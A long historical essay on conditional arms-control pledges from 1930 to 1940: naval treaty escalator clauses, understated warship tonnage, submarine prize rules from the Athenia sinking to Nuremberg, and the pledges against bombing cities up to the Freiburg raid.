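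Britain read the clause just as loosely that month, invoking it again to keep five old cruisers. According to Hansard, the navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, justified this by "the deterioration of the general international situation". He too cited no shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty. The Americans had already promised not to object. Britain undertook to use the cruisers only as anti-aircraft ships, with lighter guns, for at most five years of peacetime service, according to Papers Past. Japan kept one of its own old cruisers in response.

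By the end of the year, two of the three parties had used the clause without meeting the condition its text required, and the third had encouraged them. Washington cared more about formal notice than about good reasons. This did little harm when the ships were old and the treaty was about to expire, but the episode is weak evidence of how the clause would have worked if one party had wanted forty new destroyers in 1932.

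### The treaty of 1936

The United States, France and Britain signed a new London treaty in March 1936 without Japan or Italy. They dropped the ratios and the caps on total tonnage and kept only limits on the size and guns of each type of ship, which are easier to accept because they do not rank the parties.

The 1936 treaty also improved the exchange of information. Under the 1930 treaty, a party had to report a new cruiser, destroyer or submarine within a month after laying its keel. Under the 1936 treaty (text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), each party declared its building programme during the first four months of the year and gave the details of each ship, including its guns and designed speed, at least four months before starting work. If it made an important change to the design before work began, it had to wait another four months. The other parties therefore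 learned of a ship before construction began, though they still had to rely on the builder's own figures for its size.

The escape clauses were more elaborate than in 1930:

| Article | Event that frees a party | What the party may then do | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(2) | Any power's cruiser building materially affects its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, which Article 6(1) otherwise forbids until 1943 | The usual four months' notice of a new ship |
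| 24 | It goes to war | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None, but it must notify the others promptly |
| 25 | A power outside the treaty authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns until the treaty ends, and change the current year's programme | Three months, with consultation |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances, apart from building by parties within the limits | Change the current year's programme only | Three months, with consultation |

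A party now had to consult the others before an increase. Article 25 also applied only if somebody had built, bought or at least authorised an oversized ship. Article 26 let a party judge for itself whether that article's condition was met, as Article 21 had, but allowed it only to build more ships, not bigger ones.

The limit on battleship guns had its own condition. It would fall from 16 inches to 14 only if all the Washington powers agreed by 1 April 1937, and otherwise would automatically return to 16. Britain had wanted the smaller gun, largely to save money, and designed its new King George V battleships around it. As Matthew Wright explains on the naval history website Navy General Board, the Admiralty expected Japan to refuse and hoped to put 16-inch guns on its next ships. But heavy guns take so long to make that Britain had to order them by late 1936, and Japan would not answer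 before the deadline. Britain therefore ordered three more ships with 14-inch guns. Japan refused in the spring, and the United States, on a later schedule, gave its new battleships 16-inch guns.

This put Britain at a disadvantage because it had to commit its factories months before the condition was settled. Japan did not have to reply early, and its silence was enough to leave Britain with the smaller gun.

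### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

In early 1938 the three treaty powers had to decide whether Japan was building battleships above the limit. Japan was free to do so, but Article 25 would then let the treaty powers exceed the limit too. In February the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building such ships, according to Hansard. He was replying to a member who had mentioned ships of 43,000 tons. The powers had asked Japan directly, and it had refused to tell them.

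Japan briefly seemed as if it might answer. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Japanese ambassador in London asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan was not building and did not intend to build ships over the limits, figures for its largest ships and guns, and a warning if it changed its mind. It was willing to keep the figures unpublished. The exchange produced no assurances. Meanwhile, France told Britain and the United States that it had not been able to establish with certainty that Japan was building ships over the limits.

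*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records a disagreement among American officials over which article to use. The Navy wanted Article 25, which would free the United States to build bigger ships for the rest of the treaty. Davis thought the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built an oversized ship, and preferred Article 26. Hull agreed with Davis about the evidence, writing in a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that the trigger for Article 25 had occurred. But he also wanted the freedom to build battleships of any size, which Article 26 would not give him.

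The United States gave way and accepted the use of Article 25 on the ground that Japan had refused to provide information about its ships, although the article's text required a ship outside the treaty limits. The formal notices went out around 1 April, and The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938) reported that the British and American letters cited the lack of Japanese assurances.

Britain and the United States were right that Japan was building a battleship above the treaty limit, which met the condition for invoking the escalator clause, although nobody outside Japan could prove it. Japan had laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons. The British and American estimate had been at least 43,000, so they based their response on a ship about two thirds the size of the real one. Japanese naval circles, quoted in Papers Past, said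 that bigger American ships would compel Japan to build bigger ones too, when the *Yamato* had already been under construction for nearly five months.

The three-month wait gave the parties time to agree on a new ceiling, though Hull had not wanted one. The Americans then named 45,000 tons as the lowest figure they could accept (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*), and a later State Department telegram offered Britain that figure or no limit. The British wanted a limit nearer 40,000, partly because their home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. On 30 June 1938 the three powers signed a protocol for 45,000 tons. Hansard shows that Britain announced it would not exceed 40,000 for the time being and signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. France had already said that it would stay at 35,000 unless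 another European power exceeded that figure.

### Ships heavier than their declared weight

The *Yamato* broke no treaty, since Japan's obligations had ended in 1936. Other ships did exceed the weights that their governments declared, and no party ever invoked an article over them. Post-war figures differ by a few hundred tons from one reference book to another, but the excess was much larger than that:

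| Ship and year of completion | Navy | Declared standard tons | Actual standard tons, roughly | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zara*, cruiser, 1931 | Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| *Mogami*, cruiser, 1935 | Japan | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| *Admiral Hipper*, cruiser, 1939 | Germany | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
| *Littorio*, battleship, 1940 | Italy | 35,000 | 40,700 | 16% |
| *Bismarck*, battleship, 1940 | Germany | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

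Germany had never signed the Washington Treaty or the London treaties, and its obligations came from its agreements with Britain. Japan also fit more tonnage within its quota by declaring low weights for its ships. It built four *Mogami*-type cruisers and understated their combined weight by about 10,000 tons, more than the declared weight of one such cruiser.

A government could easily hide 6,000 tons on a battleship 800 feet long and 118 feet wide by understating its draught by a little over three feet. A ton of sea water fills about 35 cubic feet, so a ship of that size sinks about one foot deeper for every 1,800 tons added. An attaché who noticed the ship sitting low in the water could not tell whether the extra weight was armour or fuel, and the treaties did not count fuel towards a ship's tonnage.

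Wright argues that even a government with strong suspicions had reason to keep quiet, because accusing another power of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law. Such a charge would have had consequences well beyond naval affairs and required solid evidence, which nobody had. It would have achieved little, because the escalator clauses covered building by powers outside the treaties, and a government that caught a fellow party cheating could only protest, call a conference or leave. The Americans also had their own tonnage to explain. They listed the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each, the most the Washington Treaty allowed, and justified some 3,000 tons more by an allowance for adding protection to existing ships.

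The cheating mattered less to the treaties' fate than might be expected from the figures, because most of the excess came to light only after the war and so cannot have caused any country to leave in the 1930s.

### Whether the clause saved the limits or dissolved them

Without the escalator clause, Britain would probably not have accepted a cap on its destroyers in 1930 while France and Italy remained free to build, and without Britain there would have been no caps on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. In 1936 the clause let Britain keep ships it thought it needed without violating the treaty or withdrawing from it. When the 35,000-ton limit collapsed in 1938, a similar clause led to a higher limit, which Germany also accepted. France and Britain promised to stay below it. The parties also had to give notice and reasons, which kept them talking. The 1938 talks changed the result, since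 the Americans had at first wanted no ceiling.

On the other view, the clause only made the treaties' collapse more orderly. Nobody invoked Article 21 until the treaty had less than six months to run, so it explains little of the earlier restraint, which probably owed as much to tight budgets. Britain's decision to invoke it over submarines in Europe then let three navies on two oceans keep about 107,000 tons of old destroyers and submarines. The New Zealand Herald approved of the decision but complained that the safeguard had become "an instrument of disquiet". In 1938 the parties set the new ceiling at the lowest figure that the most ambitious of them would accept, and the United States then built its *Iowa* class up to it. A ceiling chosen that way does not restrain the country that most needs restraining. War broke out fourteen months after the ceiling was set, too soon to show whether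 the others would have stayed below it.

Neither view explains why the ratios ended. Japan gave notice in 1934 under the ordinary right to terminate, so the Washington Treaty would have ended on the same day even without Article 21. Japan objected to the ratio itself, so permission to exceed its quota when an outsider built warships was of little use to it. The 1930 treaty had already given Japan equality in submarines and 70% of the British and American destroyer tonnage, and it still wanted to leave. France and Italy did not want the ratios renewed either. The caps on total tonnage failed because most of the powers no longer thought them fair or useful, and better drafting of the escalator clause would not have changed that.

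The 35,000-ton limit is a different case, because there the clause did let Japan's departure weaken the limit for the powers that remained. But the alternative was probably worse. Without Article 25, the United States would have had to hold its battleships to 35,000 tons while Japan secretly built ships of unknown size, and Congress and the Navy are unlikely to have accepted that for long. More likely, the United States would have left the treaty, and no power would have had a limit.

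## Disputed definitions in the rules on submarine warfare, 1930 to 1941

The London Treaty's limits on warships ran out at the end of 1936, but its rule on submarines, Article 22, had no expiry date. In November 1936 the treaty's five signatories restated the rule in a separate protocol and invited other states to accept it. Germany was the first to do so.

The submarine rules had no clause releasing a state whose enemy broke them. But on 3 September the UK Government (1939) sent Washington a joint declaration with France that put these rules under the same condition as the pledge on bombing, so that a breach of "any of the restrictions" would release the Allies. A German submarine torpedoed a liner that evening, which under this wording could have freed the Royal Air Force to bomb German cities.

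### The rule and its undefined term

Article 22, which NavWeaps prints in full, required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships. These were the old prize rules, under which a warship stopped a merchant ship, sent a party aboard to inspect it, and then released, captured or sank it. Before sinking it, the attacker had to put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and sea allowed it and land or another ship was near. A merchant ship lost this protection if it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

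The submarine article of the 1930 treaty did not define "merchant ship". Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, trace the omission to the Washington conference of 1922, where Britain tried and failed to have submarines abolished and the delegates drafted an earlier version of the rule, which never came into force. The head of the Italian delegation suggested defining the term. Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, replied that no term in international law had been better understood, and that a definition would only weaken and confuse it.

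### Why obeying the rule endangered a submarine

A submarine is safe only while it is hidden, but to obey Article 22 it had to surface, send some of its crew across to the merchant ship and wait for them to come back. A single shell that would do little harm to a large cargo ship could sink the submarine.

In September 1939 the German submarine U-30 stopped the British steamer *Fanad Head*. Aircraft appeared while the boarding party was still on the ship, and the captain had to choose between fighting and abandoning his men. He fought, recovered them and sank the steamer. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, concluded in his headquarters diary, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1939), that the prize rules took away a submarine's main strengths, surprise and the ability to dive.

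Rescuing survivors could endanger a submarine. In September 1942, U-156 sank the troopship *Laconia*, found that it had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners, and radioed openly for help, promising not to attack any ship that came. An American bomber attacked the submarine while it was towing lifeboats. Dönitz then ordered his captains to stop rescuing survivors.

The rule was workable only if merchant ships sailed unarmed and without escorts, and did not call for help when stopped. It also restricted Germany much more than Britain, which could stop German trade with surface ships. Germany had no comparable surface fleet and needed submarines to attack British trade. Fenrick, in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*, sees some basis for the view that the rule favoured surface naval powers, above all Britain, which had adopted it as a fallback after failing to outlaw submarine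 attacks on trade.

### The sinking of the *Athenia*

German submarines began the war under strict orders to obey the rule. Hitler hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and the United States, and unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring America into the First World War. Germany also had little to gain from breaking the rule so early. According to Legro, it had some 26 ocean-going submarines, of which about a third could normally be on station at once, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. According to a timeline in the National Archives' *The battle that frightened Churchill*, Dönitz reminded his crews of the prize restrictions at 14:00 on 3 September, three hours after Britain declared war.

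That evening U-30, under Joseph Lemp, torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* without warning about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Lemp said he had taken it for an auxiliary cruiser, a civilian ship converted into a warship, because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both details, noting that the evening was clear and that U-30 came close enough for its crew to see the lifeboats and the lack of guns. He still thinks it unlikely that Lemp meant to sink a passenger liner, and attributes the mistake to the aggressive training of U-boat crews.

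Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which, in Legro's judgment, broke the spirit of the rule if not its letter. The mistake was understandable, because British officials knew at once that a U-boat had probably sunk a liner but could not see the orders its captain had disobeyed.

Germany could have corrected the mistake by admitting it and accepting some reply, as a contrite player does in the game-theory models. At first, Hitler and Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, were convinced that no U-boat could have sunk the liner, and only Dönitz suspected one of his own captains. The leadership learned the truth when Lemp returned on 27 September, but it went on denying responsibility. *Extract from Lemp's war diary, 22 August to 10 September 1939* omits the sinking. *Extract from the War Diary of the Chief of U Boats* (1939), from Dönitz's log, credits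 U-30 with two freighters and does not mention the liner. At Nuremberg the prosecutor presented that page as part of a cover-up.

### From ships that used their radios to all British ships

The *Athenia* did not end German restraint. Hitler responded by forbidding attacks on any passenger liner. Over the next six weeks, however, Germany withdrew protection from one kind of ship after another:

| Date of order, 1939 | Ships that lost protection | Limits that remained |
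|---|---|---|
| By 21 September | French ships in convoy | Only north of the latitude of Brest |
| 24 September | Ships that used their radio when stopped | Submarines were to capture or sink them |
| 2 October | Ships sailing without lights | Only near Britain and France, as far west as 7° W |
| 4 October | Ships sailing without lights, as far west as 15° W, and enemy merchant ships known to be armed | Passenger ships still exempt unless they carried troops |
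| 17 October | All enemy merchant ships | Passenger liners kept some protection until November |

Most of these orders responded to measures British ships took to protect themselves. Returning U-boat crews told Dönitz that ships very often used their radios when ordered to stop, and that in several cases aircraft had then appeared. The crews therefore saw a merchant captain's call for help as a call for bombers. Ships sailed without lights to hide from submarines, but the German navy argued that any darkened ship near the British or French coast must be presumed to be a warship. In October, *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* records that U-35 met the darkened liner *Aquitania* in the Channel and let it go because permission to attack such ships did not arrive until 48 hours later.

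Arming merchant ships caused the most trouble. Britain had prepared to do this before the war. Its *Defence of Merchant Shipping Handbook* of 1938 allowed captains to fire first on a submarine if the enemy had adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and later instructions told them that the enemy had done so. The handbook was itself a conditional pledge, because British restraint depended on German policy as judged by the British government.

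Otto Kranzbühler, Dönitz's lawyer at Nuremberg, argued that an armed ship was already resisting. Lawyers generally agreed that sailing in an enemy convoy counted as active resistance, so a submarine could sink a fast, unarmed liner without warning if a slow trawler with two guns was escorting it. Kranzbühler thought it absurd that the liner should regain its protection by leaving the trawler behind and mounting two guns, or even six, on its own deck. The opposing argument is that carrying a gun only for defence is not resistance until someone fires it. Kranzbühler replied that a submarine captain could not tell a defensive gun from an offensive one and would not survive waiting to find out.

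Submarine captains often could not see a ship's gun, as the German naval staff admitted in its diary (translated in the American Office of Naval Intelligence's *War Diary of the German Naval Staff*, 1948). The order of 4 October therefore also let submarines attack any ship that the staff announced as armed.

On 1 October the two sides argued over the radio about who had attacked first. The British Admiralty told its merchant ships that some of them had attacked submarines in the previous few days, and that Germany was threatening to treat every British merchant ship as a warship in return. It denied the German account but warned captains to be ready for a change of policy. That evening it announced that German submarines were using new tactics and called on British ships to ram them. In his log, Dönitz described the ramming instruction as Britain's answer to a German warning about merchant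 ships attacking submarines that were following the prize rules.

The rule protected merchant ships because they posed no threat to warships. Carrying a gun, sending radio reports or sailing under escort made them more of a threat. Governments could reasonably order these precautions, especially after the *Athenia*, but each one gave submarines a reason to attack without warning, which in turn gave merchant ships more reason to take precautions. Britain and Germany could each blame the other for starting this cycle, Britain by citing the *Athenia* and Germany by citing the handbook or a steamer that called in bombers. Even a neutral observer who knew all the facts would have had to decide what counted as a merchant ship before settling the argument.

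### Whether Germany would have broken the rule anyway

There is good evidence that the German navy wanted to escape the prize rules from the start. On 18 September, before Dönitz had reported the trouble with radios, Raeder told him of a plan to declare danger zones against British ships as a step toward unrestricted zones. Hitler's Directive No. 5, of 30 September, already listed the sinking of identified enemy merchant ships without warning among its exceptions to the rules. In its diary, the naval staff called the order on armed ships a provisional measure until it became possible to permit attacks on all of them, and described the British call to ram submarines as a "welcome pretext".

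In a memorandum of 22 September, which Legro cites, some staff officers suggested that the navy quietly let captains sink darkened ships and falsely record in their diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz and another officer testified at Nuremberg that the navy never issued such an order.

However, German submarines obeyed the rule in many cases, even when doing so put them at some disadvantage. In early October 1939, U-35 took the entire crew of a Greek steamer on board and landed them on the Irish coast. Germany kept the first zone for attacking darkened ships small so that an American steamer could leave Ireland undisturbed. The naval staff in Berlin was still informing the Foreign Office before loosening the rules.

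The timing suggests that diplomacy mattered more than the arming of British merchant ships. On 6 October Hitler made a public peace offer that included a conference on submarine warfare. *Legal Rights in the War at Sea* (1939), written that month, remarked that no conference was necessary if Germany wanted humane submarine warfare, because the treaty of 1936 already covered it. The British prime minister rejected the offer on 12 October, and five days later Germany ordered attacks on all enemy merchant ships. Germany would probably have abandoned the rule within months even if every British merchant ship had sailed unarmed.

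The British precautions still made a difference, because they let Germany abandon the rule gradually. A single order in September 1939 to sink every British ship would have been an obvious breach, with the United States watching. Instead the German navy removed protection from ships that used their radios, then darkened ships, then armed ones, and could defend each step as an interpretation of the rule. By the end of the year its leaders had concluded that escalating gradually without a proclamation worked best. A clear definition of a merchant ship would have made the first breach easier to recognise, though it would not have changed what Germany wanted.

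### The *Salmon*, the *Bremen* and the British zones

British submarines kept obeying the rule after Germany had largely stopped. On 12 December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop. A German aircraft drove the submarine off. The captain wrote in his patrol report that he had no special instructions about the *Bremen* and considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had stressed at the start of the war. According to Legro, the liner was being used as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without surfacing. The captain had made the opposite mistake to Lemp's by treating a legitimate target as a protected ship.

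Britain gave up little through restraint because its surface ships had already cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas. Legro puts more weight on the low regard for submarine attacks on merchant shipping in British naval culture. Either way, British restraint did not depend on German restraint from day to day, and it outlasted the German order of 17 October by almost six months.

British restraint ended in April 1940, when Germany invaded Norway and had to supply its army by sea, which gave Britain a use for unrestricted attacks. Churchill, then the navy minister, told the Commons on 8 May that since early April British submarines off Jutland had been under orders to sink all German ships without warning by day, and all ships at night. The night order applied even to neutral ships with their lights on. In August 1940 Germany declared the waters around Britain a zone in which it would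 sink any ship.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

In 1922 the American delegation's advisers reported that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any government that attempted unlimited submarine warfare. On the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Chief of Naval Operations secretly ordered the Pacific Fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare."

The semi-official American history that Fenrick quotes calls this a reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act done to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts, but concedes that military necessity was the real reason. A reprisal is meant to change the enemy's behaviour, and a secret order can do so only once the enemy feels its effects. Fenrick also cites research finding that the navy had decided on unrestricted submarine warfare some time before Pearl Harbor. It had built long-range submarines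 and planned to use them against Japan's economy. Japan's attack was the occasion for the order, but on this account the American decision did not depend on how Japanese submarines treated merchant ships.

The Soviet Union stayed neutral in the Pacific until August 1945, and its ships carried goods between Siberia and North America through the American war zone. Fenrick reports that American submarines did not interfere with them. The ships remained safe because nobody disputed that they were neutral.

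### How the Nuremberg tribunal treated Dönitz

After the war the Allies charged Dönitz with waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol. His lawyer, Kranzbühler, set out to show that the Allies had done the same. According to Harbin's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, Kranzbühler got the idea of questioning Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, from a book on the Pacific war that he found in an American library. The American judge insisted that the written questions go to Nimitz. Nimitz answered that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so put the submarine at undue additional risk or kept it from its mission.

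The tribunal did not find Dönitz guilty for his attacks on British armed merchant ships. But it held that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones broke the Protocol, because states had known about such zones since the First World War and had made no exception for them. It sentenced him to ten years on other grounds, leaving his breaches of submarine law out of the sentence and citing the British order of 1940 and American practice in the Pacific. Fenrick calls this the only known case in which a defendant at a war crimes trial succeeded by pleading that the other side had done the same.

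Mallison and Mallison find the distinction between British and neutral ships unworkable. Neutral ships often sailed in the same convoys as British ones, and from the summer of 1940 Britain denied port facilities across the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed neutral ships into British service. They also argue that the Protocol's silence about zones could equally mean zones were lawful. Their criticism is weaker for the first year of the war, before the warrants existed. Dönitz warned Raeder in September 1939 that a submerged submarine often could not identify a ship's nationality in time, so zones aimed only at British ships would either kill many neutrals or let many British ships escape under neutral flags.

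Harbin argues that the judgment made breaking the Protocol an offence that nobody would punish. The rule is still in force, and the US Navy's handbook for commanders recognises it but lists exceptions. These include cases where the merchant ship sails in convoy, carries more weapons than it needs against pirates or terrorists, or helps the enemy's military intelligence. Another exception applies when the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into its war effort and obeying the rule would endanger the submarine or defeat its mission. In a war on the scale of 1939 to 1945, that exception could cover nearly every cargo ship. Fenrick thinks the rule can still protect ships in smaller wars, such as those in Korea and the Falklands, where many merchant ships keep trading and take no part in the fighting.

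## Accidents and contested breaches in the pledges against bombing cities, 1938 to 1940

A treaty covered submarine warfare when the war began. Governments had been trying to write one for air warfare since 1922, but no such treaty bound Britain, France and Germany. The closest equivalent was the 1907 Hague rules on land war, which protected undefended towns but were written when aeroplanes were still rare.

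### Attempts to agree a rule

Lawyers from six countries met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 and drafted a code for air war. It banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians and listed the targets a crew could attack: armed forces, military works and depots, well-known arms factories, and transport lines used for military purposes. If a crew could not hit such a target without bombing the population indiscriminately, it had to leave the target alone. No government ratified the code.

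The Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, tried to limit the aircraft themselves. President Herbert Hoover of the United States proposed abolishing bombers. But an airline could convert its passenger aircraft into crude bombers, so a ban seemed to require international control of civil aviation as well. Britain also wanted to go on bombing rebels in places such as Iraq, which it called bombing for police purposes in outlying regions. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference never produced a treaty.

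By the summer of 1938 aircraft had bombed Guernica, Barcelona and Canton. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, offered the House of Commons three principles on bombing, and that autumn the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted them on a British proposal. Under the League's version (Hansard, 1939), intentional bombing of civilian populations was illegal, targets had to be legitimate military objectives that the attacker could identify, and attackers had to avoid bombing nearby civilians through negligence. In March 1939 a member of Parliament asked when the resolution would come into operation, and the government could say only that practical steps were under consideration.

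Whether a raid broke the three principles depended on what the attacker intended and how much care he took. People in a bombed street could not see either, so governments that accepted all three could still disagree about a particular raid.

### What each government promised

Roosevelt's appeal of 1 September 1939 asked governments to rule out the bombing of "civilian populations or of unfortified cities" (Roosevelt, 1939), which protected places as well as people. The replies protected people but defined the limit by type of target. The French reply that Bullitt (1939) cabled to Washington restated the request without mentioning cities. A railway yard full of troop trains in an unfortified city was arguably off limits under Roosevelt's wording but a proper target under everybody else's.

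| Government | Limit | Trigger | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Bomb only "strictly military objectives" | Any opponent fails to observe the same rules scrupulously | Not stated on 1 September; two days later, any action it considered appropriate |
| France | Bomb only "strictly military objectives" | The enemy fails to observe the restrictions France had placed on its own air force | Any action it considered appropriate |
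| Germany | Bomb only military objectives | Opposing air forces do not keep to the same rule | Not stated, but the order to the air force would lapse |

None of the three governments said publicly what a military objective was. Britain had a detailed definition, and on 12 September its ambassador in Washington, Lothian (1939), sent it to the American secretary of state, asking that it not be made public on any account. He added that France had issued similar instructions and that Poland was understood to have agreed to do the same.

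The British Embassy's enclosure allowed commanders to attack naval, army and air force units and their establishments, troop transports, military stores, and roads and railways in military use. It did not authorise attacks on factories, and it ruled out bulk stocks of fuel unless they belonged to the armed forces or lay in military dumps. It also forbade attacks on some clearly military targets, such as anti-aircraft guns in the middle of a town, because commanders could not expect the damage to stay near the guns.

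Germany never saw this list. The Allied declaration of 3 September released Britain from its pledge if Germany broke the restrictions the Allies had set for themselves. A German raid on an aircraft factory could therefore have released Britain even if the German government sincerely regarded the factory as a military objective. The embassy said the purpose of the instructions was "not to define legitimate military objectives". They were stricter than international law required, and Britain meant to follow them only at the outset of the war. It presumably kept them secret because a published list would have been hard to loosen later.

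The instructions also contradicted the threat in the public pledge. Britain privately told its commanders not to relax the restrictions without further orders, "even in retaliation for indiscriminate bombing by the enemy".

### Warsaw

German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September 1939, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1943). The minister gave 3 September as the date of Hitler's reply to Roosevelt, but the reply mentions the Reichstag speech "of to-day", which Hitler delivered on 1 September. Hitler therefore made the promise on the day of the first raids. The Polish government told Roosevelt that its civilian losses had already made German compliance doubtful, according to *Britain, France Will Fight “Civilised” War* in New Zealand's Northern Advocate (1939).

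Whether these raids broke the pledge depended on whether they were judged by their targets or by the state of the city's defences. German aircraft mainly targeted airfields and aircraft factories around the city, which Germany could call military objectives. Under Roosevelt's wording, bombing a city that was not yet defended was a breach whatever the crews were aiming at.

The German position changed in the middle of the month, when German troops had reached the outskirts of Warsaw. Kirk (1939), the American chargé d'affaires in Berlin, sent home a communiqué from Hitler's headquarters. In it, the German high command complained that the Poles had called on civilians to fight in the streets and had shelled their own capital. It said it would now break resistance in such places "with all the means at its disposal", and it blamed the Polish government for the consequences. Hitler had made his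 order depend on how opposing air forces behaved, but the high command did not accuse the Polish air force of anything. Germany had replaced the condition in its pledge with one that any defended town would meet.

In London, The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) treated the communiqué as Germany's "delayed but definitive answer" to Roosevelt. The magazine thought it had been obvious that Germany could accuse an enemy of unlawful methods whenever it liked. Roosevelt was more cautious. Replying to a telegram from the Polish president on 18 September, Roosevelt (1939), in *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, wrote that reports from American officials on the spot had deeply shocked him. Although his government was the one best placed to act as a neutral umpire, he did not declare that Germany had broken its promise, and instead asked all the belligerents to renew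 their orders against bombing civilians.

The heaviest raid came on 25 September, when German aircraft dropped more than 500 tons of high explosive and about 70 tons of incendiaries on Warsaw. Estimates of civilian deaths from shelling and bombing over the whole siege usually range from 20,000 to 25,000. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing was lawful. Legro notes that some regard the city as defended and therefore open to attack, while others call the bombing plain terror.

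Britain and France had ample grounds to declare themselves released, since their pledges depended on the conduct of all their opponents, but they did not bomb German cities. The British instruction not to retaliate went to Washington during the siege, so London had decided not to use the release it had publicly reserved. British ministers held back mainly because they thought Germany's bomber force was much stronger than their own, not because of how they read the law. France feared raids on its cities that it could not stop. Lord Strabolgi's view that an attack on any ally counted as an attack on Britain did not become policy.

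Britain responded proportionately to a smaller incident in March 1940. On 16 March, German aircraft attacking the British fleet at Scapa Flow killed a civilian in Orkney. Three nights later, Britain sent 50 bombers against a seaplane base on the German island of Sylt, choosing a target with no town around it. Germany did not escalate, and neither side bombed the other's cities for almost two more months.

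### Six raids and the start of the Blitz

The German offensive in the west began on 10 May 1940. Between then and September, a series of raids took Britain and Germany from restraint to the bombing of each other's capitals. The figures below are the ones most histories give, and some remain in dispute:

| Date, 1940 | City or region hit | Attacker and number of aircraft | Intended target | People killed |
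|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | Freiburg | Germany, 3 | An airfield in France | 57 |
| 11–12 May | Mönchengladbach | Britain, 37 sent | Roads and railways | 4 |
| 14 May | Rotterdam | Germany, about 100 sent, 57 of which bombed | Dutch positions near the river bridges | 800 to 900, though some recent counts exceed 1,000 |
| 15–16 May | The Ruhr | Britain, 99 sent | Oil plants, steelworks and railways | Few |
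| 24–25 August | London | Germany, about 12 | Oil installations and aircraft factories east of the city | 4 to 9 |
| 25–26 August | Berlin | Britain, 50 to 80 over the city | Factories and Tempelhof airport | None |
| 7 September | London | Germany, about 350 in the first wave | The docks and the East End | About 430 |

### Freiburg

On the first afternoon of the offensive, bombs fell on Freiburg, a German city near the French border. That evening German radio blamed enemy aircraft. The official news agency called Freiburg an open city without military installations and threatened that Germany would answer every further deliberate raid on the German population by sending five times as many aircraft against a British or French city.

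The aircraft that bombed Freiburg on 10 May 1940 were German. In the 1950s the state government of Baden-Württemberg asked the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich to investigate the bombing. Hoch (1956), in *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, traced the attack to three Heinkel 111 bombers that had left Landsberg in Bavaria to attack an airfield near Dijon. They lost the rest of their squadron in cloud over the Black Forest, saw a city with an airfield through a gap in the cloud, and bombed it.

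Two pieces of evidence strongly suggested that the three aircraft had bombed Freiburg, not Dijon. The officer leading them landed too soon after dropping his bombs to have flown back from Dijon, but the time fitted a flight from Freiburg. An unexploded bomb also had its whistle, which made it scream as it fell, attached with both rivets and screws. Only three airfields had repaired their whistles that way, and of those, only Landsberg had sent out bombers at that hour.

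The German authorities could have known most of this on the day. Lookouts on a hill above Freiburg had seen the German crosses on the aircraft through binoculars. At about five o'clock the regional air command reported these sightings to air force headquarters and noted that the only French aircraft in the area could not have been there in time. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was furious and ordered a court-martial investigation. A few hours later, when the radio blamed the enemy, he was seen rubbing his hands with pleasure. The judge assigned to the case was later told to drop it, because Hitler could no longer retract the story without damaging Germany's prestige.

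Hoch found the same deception as in the *Athenia* case, but there the German leaders had at first believed their own denial. At Freiburg somebody in authority almost certainly knew the truth before the broadcast. In the terms of the game-theory models, this was a false alarm manufactured by the accuser, and better monitoring would not have prevented it. The British and French knew that their aircraft had not been over Freiburg, but they could not prove it to Germans or to neutrals. Ordinary witnesses would not have settled it either. Fifteen years later, people who had been in Freiburg remembered anything from one to eighteen aircraft.

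Germany did not carry out its threat at once. Arnold's *Freiburg in den (Luft)kriegen* quotes the diary of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who wanted to exploit the raid further but thought Germany should first win control of the air in the west. He kept the photographs of the dead children ready. A pamphlet containing them appeared in several languages later that year, when Germany was bombing London and wanted to present the attacks as retaliation. In his New Year message for 1941, Hitler still claimed that England had started bombing cities at Freiburg.

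The truth about the Freiburg raid took a long time to come out. In 1947 the government of Baden announced that Hitler had ordered it as a pretext, based on a former general's private opinion. The British military writer J. F. C. Fuller cited a British air ministry official for the claim that Britain had bombed Freiburg, but the official's book does not mention the city. Hoch dismissed both versions.

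### Mönchengladbach, Rotterdam and the cabinet decision

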